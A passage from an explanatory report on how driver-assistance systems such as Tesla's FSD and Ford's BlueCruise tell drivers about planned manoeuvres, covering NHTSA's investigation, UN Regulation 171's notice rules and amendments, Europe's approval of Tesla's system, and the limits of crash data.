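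- the planned response, including the car's movement and target lane;
- whether and how the car indicated that plan to the driver;
- whether the system judged the driver attentive and detected hands on the wheel;
- any alerts, and the driver's steering, braking and acceleration.

An invented timeline shows how investigators could use this information. The car is again approaching a red light at 50 km/h:

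| Time before the stop line | Software's plan | Path on the screen | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s | Stop | Ends at the line | Attentive |
| 5 s | Drive on | Ends at the line | Attentive |
| 3 s | Drive on | Runs through the junction | Attentive |
| 0.5 s | Drive on | Runs through the junction | Brakes hard |

The car stops about 7 metres past the line. The screen showed the wrong path for two seconds after the plan had changed, and by the time it was correct the driver could no longer stop at the line. The driver's inputs alone would suggest an attentive driver who braked too late. If the screen had changed at five seconds and the driver had still braked at half a second, investigators would have to consider whether the line was too hard to notice or the driver was not looking at it. They could not tell from the log, because a system can classify a driver as attentive without detecting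 whether the driver has seen or understood the screen.

For incidents without a crash, NHTSA asked whether and when the car had issued an alert, and requested logs, videos and any recordings of the centre screen, but not a full timeline. These incidents matter because in some of them the driver may have seen what the car was about to do and stopped it.

NHTSA also asked how long after detection the car alerts the driver to an action that may break the law. This information is of no use when the software doesn't detect its own error, such as when it mistakes a red light for green. The agency's separate questions about planned responses cover that situation better. One is about conflicts between what the system indicates and what it plans to do.

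Tesla also has to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened, even where the indications may have been inadequate. The company has an interest in the answer, because it can more easily blame the driver for a crash that attention could have prevented. NHTSA asked for any tests Tesla had done on how drivers respond to the alleged defect, which might help check the company's judgement.

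### Tesla's response and the state of the case

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline for most of them. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 15 January, Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could process about 300 a day. Its keyword search had returned many items unrelated to traffic violations. Tesla expected to answer the detailed questions, including the timelines, for only about ten incidents a week.

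In a second memo, NHTSA gave Tesla until 9 March to supply the logs and videos. In a third, it gave the company until 13 April to supply material on its tests and software changes, but only for FSD (Supervised). Tesla's answers may therefore leave out what it learned about drivers' responses during the Beta period, when the Delft interview participants were using the system.

Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. Tesla has also sought confidentiality in NHTSA's separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla asked for one entire response to be kept confidential, so no public version exists. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on that investigation's page were either completely redacted or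 contained Tesla's redaction requests. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that, in a related case, a federal judge found that crash narratives and software versions qualified as confidential. Outside researchers may never be able to compare what the car planned with what the driver saw, even if the timelines show both.

*NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*, an October 2026 UA.News article, mentions the traffic-violation investigation but no outcome. NHTSA opened the investigation as a preliminary evaluation, which examines whether there is a potential defect. If the agency finds enough evidence that the problem may be real and significant, it moves to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA has not publicly concluded that FSD gives drivers inadequate notice, and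 its three criteria remain part of an allegation.

NHTSA moved its visibility investigation to the engineering stage in March 2026. Its review (NHTSA, 2026) had found further crashes in which FSD did not detect that its view was degraded or did not alert the driver in time. In each, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* adds that an update to the detection software would have affected only three of nine crashes. These alerts concern the system's limits rather than its next manoeuvre, but the investigation shows that NHTSA considers late warnings serious enough to investigate.

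### BlueCruise and what drivers misunderstood

Federal investigators have also examined Ford's BlueCruise, for a different kind of failure. In 2024, two cars using it hit stopped cars in fatal crashes, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. NHTSA later said that the system's limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at night and at highway speeds appeared to be a factor.

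*Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* (Jacobs) explains that the cruise control does not respond to stationary objects when the car is traveling above 62 mph (100 km/h). Ford designed it this way to avoid phantom braking for bridges and road signs. Automatic emergency braking may still intervene, but not always in time.

A driver who knows this rule can predict how the car will respond to a broken-down vehicle ahead without a new message each time. A Tesla driver could not use such a rule to predict that the car was about to leave a red light after correctly stopping for it. In the BlueCruise crashes, it matters more whether drivers knew the system's limits and were watching for stopped vehicles.

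Ford's own research had shown before the launch that people misunderstood such systems. In 2018, the company had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise on a highway in Michigan. In 2019, it tested its own developing system on Highway 101 in California. The Wall Street Journal read hundreds of pages of the company's documents without the redactions in the public versions, and reports these results:

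| System | What drivers did or believed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise, 2018 | Missed the first flashing green light telling them to take the wheel | 80% |
| Super Cruise, 2018 | Believed the system would return the car to its lane if the steering failed | One in four |
| Ford's system, 2019 | Believed the system would return the car to its lane | 60% |
| Ford's system, 2019 | Failed to engage the correct cruise control button | More than half |
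| Ford's system, 2019 | Did not respond to the first prompts to take over | 10% |

Pressing the wrong button can lead to mode confusion, and believing that the car will steer back into its lane is a mistake about the system's limits. Ford was not testing whether drivers knew the car's next planned manoeuvre. But a driver who expects the car to steer back may wait for a correction that the software has not planned, so a mistake about the system's limits can lead to a mistake about what the car will do next.

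The flashing light is relevant to NHTSA's criterion of conspicuousness. It was a takeover request, not an intent message, but most drivers missed it at first even though they were taking part in a test. They noticed later warnings. If a small light announced a lane change only once, a few seconds beforehand, drivers who missed it would get no further warning.

Ford told the Journal that it had refined the dashboard graphics and alerts before the launch, and pointed to the camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road. The company said that nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the critical parts of the system after a single drive, and that it has found no sign of confusion among customers since. General Motors said the 2018 results do not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with the technology.

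One drive plausibly teaches people which button to press and when to steer, but it is less clear that it keeps them watching for stopped cars after months of uneventful motorway driving. In the 2018 test, drivers worried they would become complacent.

### How often the errors happen

Investigators need relatively few well-documented cases to establish that a failure occurs, but they cannot work out how often it occurs from the number of reports. Dividing the 2.88 million Teslas by the original 58 reports gives about one report for every 50,000 cars. This is not a failure rate, since many drivers never report an error, some reports may be mistaken, and some owners use FSD much more than others. NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles were driven each month with FSD engaged, which would help, but the agency would still need a complete count of the errors.

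In the visibility investigation, Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. According to Jalopnik, NHTSA believes that this may have led to under-reporting. In a June 2026 letter to the agency, Senator Markey's office (2026) said that a Reuters investigation had exposed dangerous gaps in the federal collection of such data.

Counts of BlueCruise incidents also depend heavily on what they include. NHTSA has received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise or Ford's other automated features. Ford says roughly three dozen of these involved crashes, nine of them with the hands-free feature. Separately, Ford has reported 32 crashes to regulators since 2021, three of them fatal, in which it suspected its driving automation was engaged.

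### What caused a particular crash

After an incident, drivers do not always know what the system was doing. In one complaint listed in NHTSA's December letter, a driver reported that their Tesla had run a red light and taken the wrong path across the junction. They wrote that dashcam footage confirmed FSD had failed to recognise the signal. The footage could show the light and the car's path, but not whether the software had misread the light or had recognised it and driven on anyway. Recordings of the display are valuable because, in this case, a green light on the screen would have pointed to a misreading.

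Reports that blame the automation can also be wrong. After a Ford pickup crashed near Toledo, Ohio, a passenger who worked as a Ford engineer told the company that her husband, the driver, had tried to switch off BlueCruise but it would not disengage. Ford later said that neither BlueCruise nor the cruise control had been active in the last 20 seconds before the crash, and that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. If so, he may have been wrong about which functions were on, but the log does not show what he believed. The data also came from Ford, which has an interest in the conclusion.

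The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reached a similar finding about a Tesla that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, overriding the system. A record that automation was engaged shortly before a crash therefore does not show that it controlled the car's final movement.

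Even investigators sometimes lack the evidence to reach a conclusion. In an earlier analysis of 956 crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot, NHTSA excluded 131 because the evidence was indeterminate, 165 because another vehicle was at fault, and 81 because the crash was unrelated to Autopilot or the system was not fully engaged. These exclusions make up 39 per cent of the total. The public has even less information. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points out that redactions limit what outsiders can learn from the federal records.

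### Would a better message have prevented the crash?

A complete timeline can show that the driver had too little notice to stop, but not that this driver would have stopped the car with more notice. The driver might have been looking elsewhere, misunderstood the message or assumed that the car knew better, as some of the Delft participants did.

If the records come mainly from crashes and complaints, comparing many incidents would not show whether telling drivers the car's plans helps them. Suppose an arrow on the screen leads 90 of 100 drivers to stop a bad turn in time, and the other ten crash. Most of the 90 may never report it. Investigators who see only the crashes will find an arrow in every case and may conclude that arrows do not work. To measure the benefit, they would also need to know how often drivers faced the same error without an arrow and what happened then.

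Comparing drivers before and after a software update might show whether telling them what the car is about to do helps them stop its errors. NHTSA asked Tesla for the dates of any relevant changes and for evidence that they had reduced, or were expected to reduce, the alleged defect. If one update had improved only the display, and drivers then stopped more of the car's errors at similar junctions, that would be good evidence that the message helped. But an update may also change how the car drives. Fewer crashes after the fix at Joppa, for example, could simply mean that the car was stopping at the light.

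## What vehicle rules and safety ratings require

NHTSA is examining whether drivers had enough notice in cars already on the road. In Europe, an authority has to approve a driver assistance system before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation No 171 covers what it calls driver control assistance systems, which it treats as SAE Level 2, and requires them to tell the driver about planned manoeuvres.

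### Command, confirmation or notice

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the original text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, came into force in September 2024. It defines a manoeuvre as a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. The system may start one only if it has not detected that the driver is disengaged. Paragraph 5.3.7.2.1.1 adds a further condition for each type of manoeuvre:

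| Type of manoeuvre | Further condition | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | The driver commands it | The car stays in its lane |
| Driver-confirmed | The driver acknowledges the system's intention | The car stays in its lane |
| System-initiated | The driver gets "sufficient notice to react" | The car may go ahead |

Before a driver-confirmed lane change, the car has to show a specific visual signal and give the driver enough time to respond. The system may propose a lane change only for a justifiable reason, and never across a lane marking that traffic may not cross. Once the driver has agreed, the system still has to check that the next lane is clear and that the reason still exists. For example, if the system proposes passing a slow lorry and the lorry turns off before the driver confirms, the car has to stay in its lane.

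When the system initiates a lane change, it has to notify the driver but does not need the driver's agreement. The 2024 text contained little else about these manoeuvres, and its paragraph of general requirements for them contained only the word "Reserved". The system must be designed to follow national traffic rules when it starts a manoeuvre itself, but the driver remains responsible whether the driver or the system starts it.

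### What the driver must be told

The paragraphs on messages to the driver are more detailed:

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 5.5.4.1.1 | Inform the driver of an ongoing manoeuvre, and of intended driver-confirmed or system-initiated ones |
| 5.5.4.1.2 | Make messages unambiguous and timely, and avoid confusion |
| 5.5.4.1.3 | Use sight, sound or touch, alone or in a suitable combination |
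| 5.5.4.1.6 | Encourage the driver to understand the system's intended control outputs |
| 5.5.4.1.8.1 | Show a proposed manoeuvre visually, and explain the timing to the approval authority |
| 5.5.4.1.9.1 | Do the same for system-initiated manoeuvres, "where possible" at least 3 seconds ahead |
| 6.2.8 | If the system calls off a lane change, give a visual signal together with a sound or vibration |

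The car can announce a lane change with a visual signal alone, but when it cancels one it must add a sound or vibration. A driver watching the mirror is therefore more likely to notice that the car has cancelled a lane change than that it is about to start one. The car must also give a sound or vibration when the speed limit changes, though the driver can switch this alert off permanently.

The notice requirement applies only to manoeuvres, which are defined as taking the car out of its lane or direction of travel, so it does not cover braking or a failure to brake. It requires no notice when a car is about to drive straight through a red light or brake for no reason on an empty motorway. The paragraph on intended control outputs is broad enough to include both cases, but it only requires messages that "encourage" understanding. The system needs a justifiable reason before it proposes a lane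 change, but the maker can leave that reason out of the message.

### Amendments in 2025 and 2026

Amendments come in numbered series, each effectively a new version of the regulation. The 01 series, adopted in 2025, introduced provisions for system-initiated manoeuvres and for systems that skip requests to put hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in charge, later voted 41 to 0 to remove references to system-initiated manoeuvres from the original version. The reason, according to GlobalAutoRegs, was that they could be misinterpreted. The three-second clause was presumably removed from the original version at the same time, and a car that changes lanes without the driver's command or confirmation needs approval under a later series.

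According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a draft 02 series also covers system-initiated manoeuvres away from motorways and when the system does not issue hands-on requests. A UN working party sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June 2026. Norway's representative was concerned that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to fully automated ones.

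China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier series were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that wrote the draft replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. But a new use needs its own evidence. Turning at a junction without a command, for example, gives the driver more to check than changing lanes on a motorway.

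Some smaller proposals from 2026 affect whether the driver can receive a message at all. Under the 2024 text, looking at the dashboard does not count as attention to the driving, and the car has to warn a driver who looks away from the relevant areas for five seconds. This is awkward for a system that announces its plans on a screen. GlobalAutoRegs lists a change that would set a three-second limit for the dashboard, apparently to allow short looks at it. It also reports that the United Kingdom proposed that makers describe what the car does if the driver becomes disengaged in the middle of a manoeuvre.

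### A motorway lane change under the 2024 wording

In the five-second lane change described earlier, the side of the car reaches the lane line 1.8 seconds after the first sideways movement. Suppose the system starts this lane change without asking the driver. An approval under a later series would have to follow that series' figures, but the 2024 wording shows how much the starting point matters.

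The three seconds run back from the start of the "intended manoeuvre". The general definition of a manoeuvre suggests that this is when the car first moves sideways. However, the regulation defines a *lane change* manoeuvre separately, and that one starts only when a front tyre crosses the line. This gives two possible times for the message:

| Time from first sideways movement | Event |
|---|---|
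| −3 s | Message due, if the manoeuvre starts with the sideways movement |
| −1.2 s | Indicator on at the latest; message due, if the manoeuvre starts at the line |
| 0 s | The car begins to move sideways |
| 1.8 s | A front tyre crosses the line |
| 3.2 s | The rear wheels have crossed the line |
| 5 s | The car is steady in the new lane, and the indicator goes off |

A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond has 2.3 seconds to spare on the first reading and half a second on the second. A driver who needs six seconds would respond too late on either reading. The indicator usually ticks, so the driver will probably hear it 1.2 seconds before the car moves, but the regulation treats the indicator as a signal to other road users and allows a shorter warning where national rules do.

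A driver who decides to refuse must be able to override the system by turning the wheel with a force of no more than 50 newtons. On a steering wheel 38 centimetres across, that is a torque of 9.5 Nm, nearly twice the 5 Nm cap in one of the shared-steering systems described earlier. A car could therefore comply with the rule and still take a lot of effort to correct.

### Which requirements can an authority test?

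UNECE uses three forms of words for its requirements. "The system shall" means that the car has to comply in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it cannot, and "shall be designed to" means that the authority mainly examines the design. The requirements that matter to the driver also differ in whether they contain anything to measure:

| Requirement | Figure in the 2024 text |
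|---|---|
| Indicator before the tyre crosses the line | At least 3 seconds, with exceptions |
| Sideways acceleration in a lane change | At most 1.5 m/s², not counting the bend |
| Steering force needed to override | At most 50 N |
| Notice of a system-initiated manoeuvre | At least 3 seconds "where possible" |
| Notice that is "sufficient" to react | None |
| Messages that are unambiguous and timely | None |
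| Messages that encourage understanding | None |

The rules for traffic behind the car show how exact the regulation can be. The system must be designed so that an approaching vehicle doesn't have to brake harder than 3 m/s² or come closer than the distance the car travels in one second. If the system has had the approaching vehicle in view for at least a second while moving sideways, it may assume that braking starts 0.4 seconds after the tyre crosses the line. The gap it needs is then

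gap = v × 1 s + Δv × 0.4 s + Δv² / (2 × 3 m/s²)

where v is the car's own speed and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is going. For a car at 100 km/h and a vehicle approaching at 130 km/h, this comes to 28 + 3 + 12, or about 43 metres. If the system detects nobody, it has to assume that a fast vehicle is just beyond the range of its sensors.

An authority can check this on a test track with two cars. It does not help when the software misses a motorcycle that is well within range, and the regulation then relies on the supervising driver. There is no comparable calculation for how much time the driver needs. The maker explains its timing to the authority, which decides whether it is good enough, and two authorities could reasonably accept different timings.

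Even a numerical requirement can be hard to test if the system learned its behaviour from data instead of following written rules. Such a system may announce a lane change three seconds ahead in one run and two seconds ahead in the next because the traffic was slightly different. A proposed supplement to the 01 series clarifies points about the repeatability of tests for these systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

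### The European decision on Tesla's system

Tesla's supervised system reached European roads through an exemption for technology that does not fit existing rules. The maker has to show that such technology is at least as safe as the rules require. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW granted the system provisional approval under this exemption on 10 April 2026. Other EU states can recognise the approval for their own roads, and Slovenia became the sixth EU country to clear the system, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla's FSD*. Approval for the whole EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, according to Dagens PS's *Därför kan Teslas FSD dröja i Europa*.

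According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), Tesla's system departs from current rules by allowing hands-off driving beyond motorways and by adapting its speed to other traffic when it cannot determine the limit with certainty. Further exemptions exist because the rules are written for separate functions, while Tesla's software works as a single whole. Traficom does not list these exemptions, so its account does not show whether they affect the notice a driver gets before a manoeuvre.

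Traficom came closer than other authorities to asking whether drivers can know the car's next move. It noted the warning in Tesla's own manual about sudden, unexpected manoeuvres. The agency concluded that drivers have to anticipate the system's errors because it sometimes reacts faster than a person can. A driver taking back the steering also has to get hold of a wheel that may already be turning. In the motorway example, a driver with half a second to spare would have no time left if reaching for the wheel took that long. Traficom was also examining overtaking on two-way roads where bends and hills block the view. The agency was nevertheless positive about the system overall and did not dispute its potential to prevent accidents.

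RDW relies heavily on driver monitoring. The car checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take over. In one statement, RDW calls FSD Supervised safer than other driver assistance systems because of this monitoring. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, calls the system "at least as safe". But Regulation 171 acknowledges that such monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver's mind is elsewhere.

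RDW tested the system for more than 18 months, on test tracks and public roads, and analysed data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe. It says that since the approval, nearly 40,000 Teslas have covered about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 kilometres per car, which gives drivers little time to become complacent. The statement also doesn't define a relevant incident, and RDW might well not count a surprise lane change that the driver corrected.

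The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, urged governments to wait. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) notes that Dutch drivers have filmed the system crossing solid lane lines. It calls for evidence that makers can control drivers' overreliance on the system over months of ordinary use. It adds that Europe has no independent body like NHTSA or the NTSB to investigate what happens afterwards.

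The dispute that delayed the vote was mostly about speed. Drivers could set the system to go up to 50 per cent above the limit it detected, whereas the 2024 text of Regulation 171 forbids a default setting above the limit. Tesla argued that the system sometimes misreads limits, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Tesla and the German transport ministry agreed on a 10 per cent margin, and that the company offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that RDW approved the lower margin in November.

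These concessions make the car's speed easier to predict and its name less misleading, but they do not give the driver earlier notice of a lane change. By 1 December the member states had still not voted, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date.

If the EU votes to authorise the exemption, the European Commission has to propose matching amendments to Regulation 171, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the same technology. Whatever notice to drivers the authorities accept from Tesla could then become the norm.

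### Ratings, China and the United States

Safety ratings can be stricter than the law because a poor rating doesn't keep a car off the market. The IIHS safeguard ratings encourage cooperative steering and call for the driver to initiate or confirm every automated lane change. A system that only gives notice of a lane change could therefore satisfy the UN rules but lose credit with IIHS. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has graded assisted driving since 2020 on how much the system helps, how well it keeps the driver engaged and how it handles emergencies. A good grade for engagement does not by itself mean that the driver learns of the next manoeuvre in time.

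China is writing its own mandatory standard for combined steering and speed assistance. It is following the UN rules closely but may not adopt them unchanged. At a UN meeting in May 2026, China's expert objected that a proposed category of "highway-like" roads did not fit the country's road classification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The category would determine where drivers can take their hands off the wheel. China will also ban misleading names for such systems from 2027, TecnoAndroid reported.

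In the United States, makers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them once they are in use, as RDW notes in its comparison of the two systems. A maker therefore doesn't have to justify the timing of its messages to an authority before sale. NHTSA's criteria that indications be accurate, conspicuous and timely come from a defect investigation, so they apply only after drivers have reported problems. They are broader than the UN notice requirement in one respect, because they cover the system's intended driving responses in general, including a failure to stop at a red light.

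### Detailed rules or freedom to design

Regulation 171 is meant to be technologically neutral, and there are good reasons not to prescribe the message in detail. Experiments have not established which display best helps a supervising driver stop a bad manoeuvre, so a detailed rule might require the wrong design for years. The requirement for a visual message already favours screens, although sound was especially effective for announcing manoeuvres in one set of simulator tests. A strict three-second minimum would be dangerous if the car had to swerve around debris, so it is sensible that the minimum applies only "where possible".

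But broad wording causes problems for drivers. Someone who rents a car should not have to work out whether a blue arrow is a request or a notice. UNECE recognises this problem in the introduction to the regulation and calls for a common standard for messages and signals so that drivers can use different makers' systems safely. Vague wording also makes it harder for investigators to say after a crash that a message came too late.

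Alternatively, a rule could specify the result and let makers choose the design. For example, it could require that attentive drivers stop an announced but unsafe lane change before the tyre reaches the line, and let safe ones proceed. A maker could meet it with a screen, a voice, a vibrating wheel or a slower lane change. However, such a test is expensive because it needs many drivers. If all 30 drivers in a trial stop the car in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent takes around 300 drivers with no failures. Regulators would also have to decide how to choose the drivers, since a rule based on people who respond in 2.5 seconds would not protect those who need six.
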